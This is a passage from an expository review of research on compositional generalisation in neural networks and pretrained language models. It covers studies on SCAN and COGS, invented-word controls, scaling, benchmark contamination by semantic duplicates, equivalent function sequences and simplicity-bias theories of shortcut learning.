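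Several findings fit this account. Mehri and Schütze's models generalised best when a linear classifier could identify the relevant category before fine-tuning. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, the vector for "jump" moved closer to the vectors of the other action words as the number of those words increased. The network could then treat "jump" like the others, although the word never appeared in a longer command during training.

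They also tested whether a network could carry a rule from one stage of training to the next. They trained a Transformer on a version of SCAN with 50 action words, then fine-tuned it on the original commands. The network did very badly on "jump" when fine-tuning could change all the weights, but its accuracy was almost perfect when they froze the encoder and decoder so that only the word vectors and output layer could change.

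The rule was available in both cases, but unrestricted fine-tuning did not preserve or use it. This is a problem for the simplest version of the mechanism, in which an available feature is enough. English T5 may have done better because pretraining had already given "jump" a vector similar to those of "walk" and "run", whereas Patel and colleagues' network was not trained on "jump" until fine-tuning.

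However, the benefit of pretraining does not depend entirely on familiar words. *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022) describes agents that carry out tasks in a simulated household. Replacing the English input with arbitrary numbers slowed learning, but with enough demonstrations the pretrained models reached similar success rates. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that "cat", "bird" and "dog" worked as well as meaningful label names.

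A language model can also contain the right information and still answer incorrectly. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether older open models, including LLaMA 2 and Gemma 2, could make inferences such as that a red car is a red vehicle but a small elephant is not a small animal. In all the model families, simple classifiers could extract relevant information from the internal vectors at rates above chance. The models' own answers were much less consistent, and larger versions sometimes did worse. On a task that contrasts "trench coat", which is a coat, with "turncoat", which is not, accuracy fell from 77% for the smallest Gemma 2 to 45% for a larger one. The classifier results show that the information was present, but not that the models used it to answer.

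### Scaling up tasks and networks

The argument for scale is most precise in work on artificial tasks, where researchers can count the possible combinations. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built each task from up to *K* components, chosen from *M* available modules. In their main experiment, a module was a matrix of weights, *Θ*, and a task was the function

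*y* = *Ω* · ReLU(Σ *z*ₖ *Θ*ₖ *x*)

Here *x* is a list of input numbers, the *z*ₖ determine how strongly each chosen module contributes, and *Ω* is an output matrix that all tasks share. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A network had to predict *y* from *x* and a description of the task. The researchers trained it on some combinations of modules and tested it on others.

Most of the networks were multilayer perceptrons, a basic design with no built-in mechanism for combining parts. Accuracy on new combinations improved with the number of training tasks and, given enough data, with network size. The number of tasks needed for near-perfect predictions grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. The pattern held whether the description was a verbal instruction, a scrambled code or a set of worked examples, though some descriptions required larger networks. It also held for a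 second set of tasks, in which the network acted in a grid world with combined rewards.

A theorem by Redhardt and colleagues helps explain the result. A multilayer perceptron can approximate every task in such a family to within an error *ε* with on the order of 1/√*ε* + *M* neurons. For a fixed error, the required size grows linearly with the number of modules, *M*. A network that memorised each combination would need far more neurons. For example, doubling the number of modules from 16 to 32 at most roughly doubles the size of the general solution, but it multiplies the number of possible three-module combinations by almost nine, from 560 to 4,960.

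The theorem proves that a compact general solution exists, but not that training will find it. Redhardt and colleagues cite other evidence that neural networks tend towards simple solutions, and their own experiments are consistent with this. The first version of their paper, from July 2025, was titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*. The later wording, "can lead to", fits the evidence better, because success also depended on which combinations the training data contained.

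Every module had to appear in training. The modules also had to be connected, meaning that no group of them could appear only with each other. If modules A and B appear only together, and C and D only together, different task families can match on every training task but differ when A is combined with C. Generalisation also suffered when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common.

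By analogy, the grid of texts and templates meets the first two conditions for its COOD cells, because neutral texts connect the two familiar templates. Yet BERT and RoBERTa mostly failed on those cells for MNLI. A likely reason is that a model can ignore the template in the grid without making errors in training. In Redhardt and colleagues' tasks, every module affects the output, so a network that ignores one does make training errors. Their result therefore doesn't show that scale overcomes a shortcut that the training data never contradict.

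When generalisation succeeded, a linear classifier could identify a task's modules from the network's internal vectors. The researchers found a related pattern when they asked four image generators for scenes such as a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt. The generators succeeded more often on types of scene whose parts were easier to identify from the generators' internal vectors. This supports the proposed link between identifiable parts and recombination, though the correlation doesn't show which causes the other.

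Scale has helped less on language tasks. *\*-CFQ* (2020) extended Google's dataset of film questions and found that accuracy on new combinations kept improving with more training data, but that the task remained difficult at every training size. As *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) recounts, Qiu and colleagues compared pretrained models of different sizes on tasks that turn sentences into formal representations. Larger fine-tuned models generally did no better than smaller ones on recombination tests, and sometimes did worse. Larger models did do better when they were given examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

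### Tests of models from 2024 to 2026

More recent models do well on many combined tasks, but a model that answers each part correctly can still fail on the combination. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested models on two-step questions, such as finding the birth year of a book's author. They also tested each step separately, by asking for the book's author and for that author's birth year, and measured how often a model answered both steps correctly but failed the combined question.

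This failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion weights, to 39% for the largest, with 405 billion, but it did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion. Among OpenAI's models, the rate was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which generates intermediate reasoning before answering. These figures cover four kinds of question, with 100 examples of each, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. They support the claim that failures become less common as models improve, but they don't show that size alone will eliminate them.

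Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked for the intermediate answer inside the three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. When the model was asked for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared in its internal vectors before the final answer. When it was asked for the birth year of a film's director, the director's name usually did not appear, even when the year was correct. The model may therefore sometimes answer a two-step question through a direct association, without working through the steps.

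Combining tasks can cause errors even when the tasks do not depend on each other. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, selected questions that a model had answered correctly all three times it was asked and put several of them into one prompt. Claude Opus 5, a leading model from Anthropic, lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy when answering ten difficult science questions together. Weaker models generally lost more. The researchers found no such decline on two sets of questions that required little reasoning.

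They attribute the errors to the models generating less reasoning per question when a prompt contains more questions. With *k* questions in a prompt, the reasoning per question was roughly *k*^*m* times its usual length, with a median *m* of −0.54 across the models and datasets they analysed, or about 29% of the usual length at ten questions. Questions that normally required long reasoning were affected most. The decline for Claude Opus 5 is therefore weak evidence that it cannot recombine parts, since the questions were independent and the model may have spent too little effort on them.

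Chained tasks are a harder test. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (November 2026), Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab called language models "still unreliable" at solving new problems made of familiar ones, despite superhuman results on some tasks. They trained a version of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, to work through long documents by writing code and passing smaller questions to other model calls. They then chose 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and arranged them in chains of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next task.

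The trained model completed 55.2% of the chains. If its chance of success on each task had stayed at 97.5%, it would have completed about 90% (0.975⁴ ≈ 0.90). The real shortfall is larger, because the model had two attempts at each task. The original Qwen3.8-27B completed 19.3%, but it solved only 57.7% of the tasks on their own, so its low score is weak evidence about the effect of combining them. Training improved performance on the chains, but much of the trained model's skill on single tasks did not carry over to them.

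Depth can be an even greater obstacle. In *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim gave eight reasoning models logical problems requiring up to 22 levels of deduction. All eight fell to chance accuracy as the depth increased. Like the deeply nested sentences in COGS, these problems test compositional generalisation in the wide sense.

The main objection to crediting pretrained models with recombination is that the test combinations may have appeared in their pretraining data. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this problem combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. They tried to reduce its influence by giving models every example in a small dataset and asking for a program that explained them all. Each example paired a string of four letters with a grid of 16 cells, and each letter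 determined four of the cells.

A program that treats each letter separately needs a table of 40 entries, while one that lists all 16 examples needs 320. Xu and colleagues scored programs from 0 to 100 by table size, with a penalty for errors. When each letter controlled one row of the grid, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 92.9. When each letter controlled four randomly placed cells, o3-mini scored 0.7 and Gemini 2.5 scored 10.0, the highest of the eleven models. These models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, could find and use the separate parts when the layout was regular, but rarely when it was arbitrary.

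## The view that apparent recombination comes from earlier exposure or repeated patterns

A high score on a recombination test is evidence of recombination only if the test combinations are new to the model. Some researchers doubt that they usually are, for two reasons. First, the withheld combination may have appeared in the model's pretraining text. Xu and colleagues tried to avoid this leakage with their letter-and-grid puzzles. Second, a test item may look new but require the same input-output rule as something in the training data. Either would make scores rise with pretraining and with more data, even if the model never learned to recombine.

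### Replacing "hedgehog" in COGS

The COGS training set contains "hedgehog" only once, as a subject, and the test set uses it as an object. This control works only if the network has not trained on other text. T5 had already trained on about a trillion tokens of web text, which almost certainly include the word in both roles.

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, compare this problem to a well-known 1958 test of children's grammar. The experimenter shows a child an imaginary creature called a "wug" and asks what two of them are called. A child who answers "wugs" must be applying a rule, but if the creature were a slug, the child might just remember having heard "slugs".

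They therefore replaced the controlled words in COGS with words that did not occur in T5's pretraining corpus, using two methods. The first replaced each word with an invented string of letters, such as "bahufowu" or "dvalcxw", which T5 splits into short pieces that already have vectors from pretraining. The second replaced each word with a single new symbol that had a new vector (an embedding). The new vectors started from random numbers, the average of the existing vectors, or spare vectors that pretraining had never used.

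Kim and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a model with 220 million weights, five times in each condition, for about 400 passes through the data. Every fine-tuned model gave the correct output for all the training sentences that contained the new words. The table shows the average percentage of correct outputs on the test items.

| Controlled words | Whole COGS test | Controlled words in new roles | Controlled words in familiar roles |
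|---|---|---|---|
| Original English words | 83.3 | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| Letter strings (four kinds) | 64.2–69.2 | 74.0–79.8 | 69.9–78.3 |
| New vectors, random start | 32.3 | 36.8 | 79.3 |
| New vectors, average start | 6.0 | 7.0 | 37.9 |
| New vectors, spare slots | 5.9 | 6.8 | 40.4 |

On the whole test, accuracy fell by 14 to 19 percentage points with letter strings and by at least 51 points with new vectors. Kim and colleagues call these differences overestimation due to uncontrolled exposure.

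The last column weakens this conclusion for the letter strings. It comes from a control test in which the words appear in new sentences but keep the role they had in training. With letter strings, accuracy fell by 19 to 27 points on this test, and by about 17 to 22 points in new roles. T5 did at least as well in new roles as in familiar ones with all four kinds of string. The drop in new roles may therefore reflect the difficulty of handling an unfamiliar word in any role. T5 has to copy the string into the output formula piece by piece, and one wrong piece makes the whole output wrong.

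The same explanation does not work for the new vectors, where accuracy was 31 to 43 points lower in new roles than in familiar ones. About 97% of T5's outputs for these items contained at least one of the new symbols, so T5 was not simply avoiding them.

Together, the two results count against the simplest version of the exposure argument. T5 had never seen "bahufowu" as an object, yet it handled the string as well in that role as in the role it had seen. However, the word apparently had to be made of vectors that pretraining had shaped. Kim and colleagues point out that a system operating on abstract symbols would not be so sensitive to how a word is represented.

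Frequent exposure to a word can also help a model even if the withheld combination never appears. Kim and Linzen found that networks trained from scratch did clearly better on controlled words when each word appeared in 100 training sentences instead of one, always in its permitted role. A pretrained model may benefit in the same way from thousands of occurrences of "hedgehog" in its pretraining data.

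One possible defence of the original scores is that web text contains no COGS formulas, so the task is new to T5 even if the words are familiar. Kim and colleagues answer that this changes the question. A test with real words can show whether a model adapts to a new task when the fine-tuning data withhold some uses of a word, but not whether the model would infer those uses without ever having seen them.

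On unmodified COGS, the largest T5 in the study again did well on words and badly on structures, scoring 97.4% on familiar words in new roles and 0.6% on new sentence structures. This fits the view that apparent recombination comes from earlier exposure, since pretraining gave the model a great deal of experience with individual words. It does not settle the question, because networks without pretraining also do worse on new structures.

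### The amount of pretraining

If new vectors cause trouble because pretraining makes a network depend on its existing ones, more pretraining should cause more trouble. Kim and colleagues tested this by pretraining seven copies of T5-small on between zero and one billion tokens of Wikipedia and comparing them with the published T5-small, which had trained on a trillion tokens of web text. All the models used new, randomly initialized vectors.

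| Pretraining tokens | Whole COGS test (%) | Controlled words in new roles (%) | Controlled words in familiar roles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 87.4 | 90.2 |
| 1 million | 67.8 | 79.1 | 83.4 |
| 5 million | 60.2 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
| 25 million | 53.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 |
| 50 million | 51.6 | 60.2 | 68.6 |
| 100 million | 78.7 | 91.8 | 94.2 |
| 1 billion | 72.2 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| 1 trillion (published T5-small) | 27.9 | 32.6 | 80.2 |

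The published model scored 27.9%, far below the 74.9% for the same network without pretraining. Kim and colleagues call this inverse scaling, meaning that performance gets worse as a model or its training data grows.

Accuracy changed less regularly between those two points than the term suggests. It fell up to 50 million tokens, then jumped above its starting level at 100 million. The correlation between accuracy and amount of pretraining was weak (−0.29, *p* = 0.07). The gap between familiar and new roles stayed between 2 and 9 points in the first seven rows and reached about 48 points only in the last. That row differs from the others in both corpus and size, with a thousandfold jump in data. The experiment shows that the published T5-small could not use new vectors flexibly, but it does not show that this inability grows steadily with pretraining.

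A pretrained model can sometimes use a newly added word vector correctly. In *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023) added vectors for two invented nouns to BERT, RoBERTa and a compact version of BERT. "Thax" stood for things that people spray or load, and "gorx" for the places where those things end up. They trained only these two vectors, on 12 sentences such as "I sprayed the thax onto the door".

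The researchers then tested the models on 78 sentence structures, including "The gorx was sprayed with the thax". The models preferred the right noun 81% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second experiment, the researchers invented a verb with its own restrictions on subjects and objects. The models did well only when the words kept the same order as in training, and did poorly on passives, which reverse it. They could use a new noun across the uses of "spray" that pretraining had covered, but they did not apply the general relation between active and passive sentences to a new verb. These results suggest that exposure to sentence contexts matters more than exposure to individual words.

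The contrast with T5 may come partly from how each team trained its models. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned every weight, so T5 could fit the lone "hedgehog" sentence without using what it had learned about nouns. Patel and colleagues had likewise found that a Transformer used an earlier rule for "jump" only when they froze most of the network. But choosing between two nouns is also much easier than writing a complete formula, so the comparison can't show whether training explains the contrast.

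### Invented words in other tests

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, repeated the letter-string test on COGS, SCAN and GeoQuery, a set of geography questions that models translate into database queries. The accuracy of T5 and of BART, another pretrained Transformer, dropped sharply. Networks trained from scratch, which start with no information about either a real word like "hedgehog" or a letter string like "bahufowu", did not show this drop, so the new datasets were not harder in themselves.

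The replacement also changed which models looked best. Sun and colleagues ranked six modelling approaches before and after it, then compared the rankings using a correlation that equals 1 when they are identical. The correlation was 0.23 to 0.29 on SCAN's "turn left" split, whereas repeating an unchanged test with different random seeds gave 0.76 on average across the datasets. A comparison between pretrained and other models can therefore depend heavily on whether the test uses real words.

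Results on inference tasks are more mixed. *Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI* (2024) replaced words that carried relevant knowledge, such as "dog" with "ozf" and "manage" with "blicke", and the results on new combinations of inferences did not depend on what the model had read in pretraining. *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (2025) trained models from the Qwen-2.5 family on logic problems written with invented words. Using new invented words changed accuracy little, but using labels such as "x2435" lowered it considerably. With these labels, the largest model scored 87% after training designed to help it learn from examples, and 58% after ordinary training. Neither the new words nor the labels had known meanings, so the difference must come from something else, such as how closely each resembled the words used in training.

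*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) found both outcomes among newer models. English speakers avoid putting adjectives such as "asleep" before a noun, and say "the child who is asleep" instead. The models followed this pattern for familiar adjectives but not for invented ones, though this may be because they did not classify the invented adjectives as part of the same group. In another pattern, a word for a container stands for its contents. The models interpreted invented words in this pattern much as people do, and larger models did better.

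Fang and colleagues removed the useful meaning of the label words by using "cat", "bird" and "dog" as label names, but RoBERTa already had well-trained vectors for all three words. Their result therefore doesn't show whether RoBERTa would have matched as well with "bahufowu" or with entirely new vectors.

### Duplicates that share content but not wording

Current models train on far more text than T5, so testers can rarely search the data for every combination. Such a search is possible for Olmo 3, an open model, because its developers published its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates. They define these as training examples that are worded differently from a test item but from which a model can learn enough to solve it. In one duplicate, the task is to write a function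 that flattens a nested list, as in the test problem, but the wording and code are different.

They searched all of the data used after pretraining and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Standard filters mostly look for shared strings of text, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

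To measure the effect of duplicates, the researchers used MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, because they had found no duplicates of it in the Olmo 3 data. They wrote four duplicates for each of 125 test items and mixed them into 10,000 fine-tuning examples, matching the rate of duplicates they had estimated for MBPP. This raised accuracy on the other 125 items, which had no duplicates, by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two Qwen models.

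These gains could easily be mistaken for a general improvement in reasoning. In related experiments on Olmo 3, training on duplicates of MuSR problems did not change accuracy on a separate set of detective stories, but the model was close to guessing on those stories either way. Training on duplicates of MBPP problems raised its accuracy on a different coding benchmark from 55% to 67%. Part of the measured effect on Olmo 3 came from a decline in the comparison model, whose accuracy on the other 125 items fell from 57% to 51% during fine-tuning. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that benchmark gains are partly shallow, but they do not claim that the gains are illusory. Exposure to a single statement can also help, since a model may answer a two-step factual question because its pretraining text stated the combined fact.

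Familiarity can act as a shortcut within a test. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues studied CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions. On one benchmark, the model has to choose between a correct caption and one that swaps the attributes of two objects. About 80% of the correct captions had pairings of object and attribute that overlapped with those in COCO, a widely used collection of captioned images, but only 42% of the swapped captions did. A model could do well by picking the more familiar caption without checking the image. When the researchers used artificial images and controlled the training pairings, accuracy fell steadily from fully seen to fully unseen pairings in all nine versions of CLIP.

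### Different sequences that compute the same function

Repetition can remain even in a dataset its builders control completely. An early hint of this came from SCAN, where networks did well on "turn left" because other commands had already produced the same action. Pruthi, D'Amour, Yuan and Jensen give a general account of such cases in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*.

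Their tasks apply several functions to a string of letters, one after another. The function "filter" keeps the vowels, "mode" returns the most frequent letter, and "sort" puts letters in alphabetical order. Here are two orders of the three functions, applied to two words:

| Input | Filter, then mode, then sort | Mode, then sort, then filter |
|---|---|---|
| banana | aaa → a → **a** | a → a → **a** |
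| pepper | ee → e → **e** | p → p → **nothing** |

The two orders give the same answer whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel, as in "banana". Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences *F* and *F*′ composition equivalent on a set of inputs *S* if *F*(*x*) = *F*′(*x*) for every *x* in *S*. If one order is in the training data and the other is in the test, a model can answer correctly on such words by computing the function it learned in training, without working out what the new order does. Functional equivalence, a related idea with its own measure, k-coverage, applies to inputs within a single fixed task.

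The researchers trained two types of small Transformer. A direct model learns to give only the final string, while a step-by-step model also writes the result after each function. Both learned from 100,000 examples and got every training example right. The researchers then tested them on orders of the functions that were missing from training.

In one dataset, the six functions were random one-to-one mappings, which replace each letter with another according to a fixed table. Applying two such mappings in succession is equivalent to using a single new table, and the researchers checked that no two sequences in the dataset produced the same table. Direct models scored 0% on unseen orders at every length from two to six functions, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect. A direct model with 12 layers instead of three followed the same pattern.

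The training data contained 24 of the 30 possible ordered pairs of mappings, and the answers for the other six could in principle be worked out from those 24. For example, suppose the training data include "A then C", "A then D" and "B then C". Because one-to-one mappings can be reversed, "B then D" is the same as applying "B then C", undoing "A then C", and applying "A then D". But the direct models were never trained on the output of a single mapping, so they would have had to learn this structure from the pairs alone. Their failure is strong evidence that they learned each sequence as a separate table, but weaker evidence about models that have also been trained on each part separately, as pretrained models often have.

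The researchers then added a seventh function that leaves the string unchanged. A sequence of six mappings now has seven equivalent versions, one for each position the seventh function can take. With a random split, most test sequences had equivalents in training, and the direct models became nearly perfect. But they needed to see four or five versions of a sequence in training before they could handle the others. A model that had learned that the seventh function does nothing should have needed only one.

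This finding affects how to read earlier results. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, reported that Transformers trained on a few sequences of random functions could generalise to a vast number of new ones, and that writing out intermediate results helped. Models that gave the final output directly had limited success. Pruthi and colleagues attribute that success to do-nothing functions, which made some new sequences equivalent to training sequences, and to an average that probably included training sequences. The success of the step-by-step models does not depend on either point.

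### How much the amount of sharing matters

Pruthi and colleagues also built a dataset from six more ordinary string functions, including "sort", "filter" and "mode". The six functions can be arranged in 720 orders. They grouped these orders into 14 classes of related sequences and varied how many test sequences shared a class with a training sequence.

| Test sequences with equivalents in training | Accuracy of direct models |
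|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Accuracy rose from near zero to about 80%. Gemma 3, a pretrained model with one billion weights, showed the same effect after fine-tuning. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that direct models succeed mainly by using equivalences.

However, the rise is far from proportional. If the models had solved about 78% of the shared sequences and none of the rest, they would have reached about 39% when half the sequences were shared, but they reached only 10%. Having an equivalent in training was evidently not enough by itself for the models to solve a sequence. The researchers note that some classes have only four to six members, which may leave too few training sequences to learn from.

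The result also depends on what counts as equivalent. The researchers ran each pair of sequences on 1,000 strings and linked the two if their outputs matched on at least 1% of the strings. Sequences connected by these links, directly or through other sequences, form a class, so two members of a class can disagree on almost every input. The researchers repeated the experiment with stricter thresholds to see how much the threshold mattered.

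| Agreement needed to link two sequences | Accuracy with no classes shared | Accuracy with all classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

At a 95% threshold, direct models scored 84% on sequences that supposedly had no equivalent in training. Sharing all classes raised the score by only seven points.

Pruthi and colleagues attribute the 84% to undetected equivalences. Two sequences that agree on 90% of inputs fall into different classes at the strict threshold, so one can be in the training set and the other in the test set. The model can then use the sequence it saw in training and still be right most of the time.

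This explanation is possible given the reported scores. When no classes are shared at the 95% threshold, every test sequence agrees with every training sequence on less than 95% of the strings. A model that treated each test sequence as one familiar sequence would therefore score below 95%, and the observed score is 84%. The scores at the 25%, 50% and 75% thresholds are also below those thresholds. At the 1% threshold, the table's 4% is slightly too high, but the paper's text gives 1% for the same condition.

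The rival reading is that some of the 84% is real recombination, but the 1% threshold makes the test too severe to show it. The 14 classes differ mainly in their last functions. For example, most sequences in one class end by shifting every letter forward in the alphabet, while those in another end with two functions that join strings. Keeping a class out of training removes a whole type of ending, along with any equivalents, so the models may fail because they were never trained on that ending.

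Deciding between these readings would require scoring the models only on strings where a test sequence gives a different output from every training sequence. High accuracy on those strings could not come from using one familiar sequence in place of another. The paper reports accuracy averaged over whole sequences or classes, which can't separate the two explanations. The random one-to-one mappings remain the better evidence for Pruthi and colleagues, because the 0% result on them does not depend on a threshold and the random split did not keep any type of ending out of training.

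### Where each function appears in training

A function can be common in training but unfamiliar in a particular position. Pruthi and colleagues call each function a module, and use "module coverage" to mean the extent to which modules appear in the same positions and beside the same neighbours in training and test. If "sort" always comes first in training, a model may learn what it does in first position without learning to apply it in third.

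They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*t*) log [*P*(*t*) / *Q*(*t*)]

Here *P*(*t*) is how often function *t* appears in the test, and *Q*(*t*) is how often it appears in training. The position measure, *D*pos, calculates this separately for each position and takes the average. The pair measure, *D*pair, does the calculation once, using how often each function directly follows another. Both are zero if the training and test frequencies match.

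Suppose there are two functions and every sequence uses both. If "sort" comes first in 60% of training sequences and 40% of test sequences, *D*pos is about 0.08 with natural logarithms. If the shares are 90% and 10%, it is about 1.76. If a function appears in a test position where it never appeared in training, *D*pos is infinite.

As *D*pos increased, accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models, except where it was already very low. Changes in neighbouring pairs had less effect on the random mappings, where accuracy did not fall much until some test pairs were missing from training altogether. The biased sampling used in these tests also reduced the number of different training sequences from 360 to as few as 50. Among models trained on equal numbers of different sequences, the effect of position was smaller for the ordinary string functions but did not disappear.

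Coverage explains failures that equivalence cannot. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect on new orders of the random mappings, which had no equivalents to exploit, so they must have applied known functions in new sequences. But they did well on sequences of other lengths only when those lengths were close to the training length, because the do-nothing functions that filled the empty places changed where the other functions appeared.

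Equivalences can mislead step-by-step models too. On the ordinary string functions, these models sometimes wrote wrong intermediate results but still gave the right final answer. This did not happen with the random mappings, where intermediate and final accuracy were identical. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that a model followed the steps it wrote down.

### Predicting the output of real programs

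Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, a pretrained model from 2024. The task, taken from a benchmark of programming problems called LiveCodeBench, was to predict a program's output for a given input. Many problems in the benchmark have several solutions that compute the same function with different code.

The researchers chose nine problems with six solutions each. They fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples, which included four of the six solutions for none, five or all nine of the problems. They then tested it on solutions it had not seen. Accuracy rose only minimally when the examples included none of the problems, but it rose substantially as they included more. The result was the same when the researchers replaced the function names with random strings, so the model was not simply linking a name to an answer.

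The improvement fits the equivalence account but also has more ordinary explanations. Two solutions to the same problem often share steps and handle the same kind of input, so training on one should help with the other even if the model processes the code line by line. Accuracy also improved on a few problems that had no solutions in the training data, perhaps because other programs there were similar. Pruthi and colleagues accept that they could not control the length, order or structure of real programs, and they do not claim that equivalence is the only cause. They argue that a test combination should count as new only if it computes a function that no training combination computes. By that standard, a new solution to a familiar programming problem is not a new combination, even if its code looks very different.

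## The view that biased data make the shortcut the easier rule to learn

A network that can represent the right rule may still learn a shortcut. The BERT models that Fang and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI had been exposed to every class of text and both templates, yet they mostly answered from the text alone. One explanation is that training favours simple rules, so when a simple rule fits the biased data as well as the intended one, the network tends to learn the simple rule. This can happen even when the test combinations are entirely new to the model. Unlike the argument from exposure, which explains why scores may be too high, this explanation shows why they can fall below chance.

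### The shortest rule that fits the data

Yang, Li and colleagues describe this preference mathematically in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026). They give every possible rule *f* a description length |*f*|, the number of bits needed to write the rule in a fixed code. The lengths must satisfy Σ 2^(−|*f*|) ≤ 1, so at most 2^*k* rules can have a description of *k* bits or fewer. The minimum description length learner picks the rule with the shortest description among those that give the right answer on every training example.

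A standard theorem limits how often this learner errs on new items from the training distribution. Let *f*\* be the intended rule, *f̂* the rule the learner picks, and *n* the number of independent training examples. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

error(*f̂*) ≤ (|*f̂*| ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n* ≤ (|*f*\*| ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*

The proof bounds the probability that a rule with an error rate above *ε* fits all *n* examples. This probability is at most (1 − *ε*)^*n*, which shrinks quickly as *n* grows. There are few short rules, so it is unlikely that any with an error rate this high fits all the examples by luck. The second inequality holds because the intended rule also fits the data, so the learner never picks a rule longer than that.

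If the intended rule takes 100 bits and there are 8,000 examples, as many as in the main Yelp experiment, the error is at most about 0.9% with *δ* = 0.05. Letting the learner choose from a million times as many rules adds only about 20 bits (log₂ 10⁶ ≈ 20) and raises the limit to about 1.1%. So on an ordinary test, a very flexible learner loses little by being able to represent many wrong rules.

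The theorem bounds error only on the training distribution, so it does not cover recombined items. In the Yelp grid, that distribution never pairs a positive review with "It is terrible". The text-only rule (answer 0 unless the text is neutral) makes no errors on the four training cells, so it satisfies the bound for any *n*, but it is wrong on every COOD item.

Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with *f*\* on all the training inputs and has a shorter description, so a minimum description length learner never chooses *f*\* when a shortcut exists. In one example, the task is to recognise graphs in which two marked points lie exactly opposite each other on a ring. In all the negative training examples, the two points lie on separate rings. Checking whether the points are connected is therefore enough to classify the training data, and is usually simpler than measuring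 the distance between them, but it gives the wrong answer when the points are connected but not opposite.

In another example, the learner must accept only strings made of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. If the training data contain every string of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 are positive. A list of those two strings can be shorter than the general rule, but it fails on 000111. The preference for short descriptions can therefore lead to memorisation as well as shortcuts.

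The text-only rule is probably shorter in the Yelp grid too. It only requires separating neutral texts from the rest, whereas the matching rule requires sorting texts into three classes, reading the template and comparing the two. This is uncertain because description length depends on the code, and nobody knows which code best describes a fine-tuned network.

### How more data can favour a longer rule

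Most real shortcuts fit the training data imperfectly. A learner that accepts some errors has to weigh the simplicity of a rule against how well it predicts. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, express this as a sum of two costs for a model *p* and *N* training examples:

total cost = *L*(*p*) + *N* · *D*(*p*)

*L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the model. *D*(*p*) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label because the model's predictions differ from the true probabilities. The shortcut has a lower *L* and the intended rule a lower *D*. Their total costs are equal when

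*N* = (*L*(intended) − *L*(shortcut)) / (*D*(shortcut) − *D*(intended))

The shortcut takes fewer bits in total until there are enough examples for the intended rule's savings on each one to make up for its longer description. If the intended rule takes 800 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch happens at 8,000 examples. If it saves only 0.01 bits per example, the switch happens at 80,000.

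To test the prediction, Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was less or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simpler but less reliable cue to the label. They estimated *L* from how quickly a network learned each feature on its own, adding up the network's excess error as the training set grew. They then trained new networks on datasets of different sizes and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled the digits or the colours among the test images.

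The networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on shape when data were plentiful. They switched earlier when colour was less reliable, as the formula predicts. In a second set of experiments, each image also carried a watermark that was highly predictive but hard to learn, because the network had to memorise many patterns. With more data, reliance on shape rose and then fell as the networks began to use the watermark instead. Across both sets of experiments, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

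This is good evidence for the theory in a setting where each feature can be isolated. But the networks were image classifiers without pretraining, and the theory treats each model as using only one feature, while the real networks moved gradually from one to the other. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining lowers *L* for the intended rule, because the model has already learned much of the structure it needs. That would let a fine-tuned model learn the intended rule from less data, but they did not test this.

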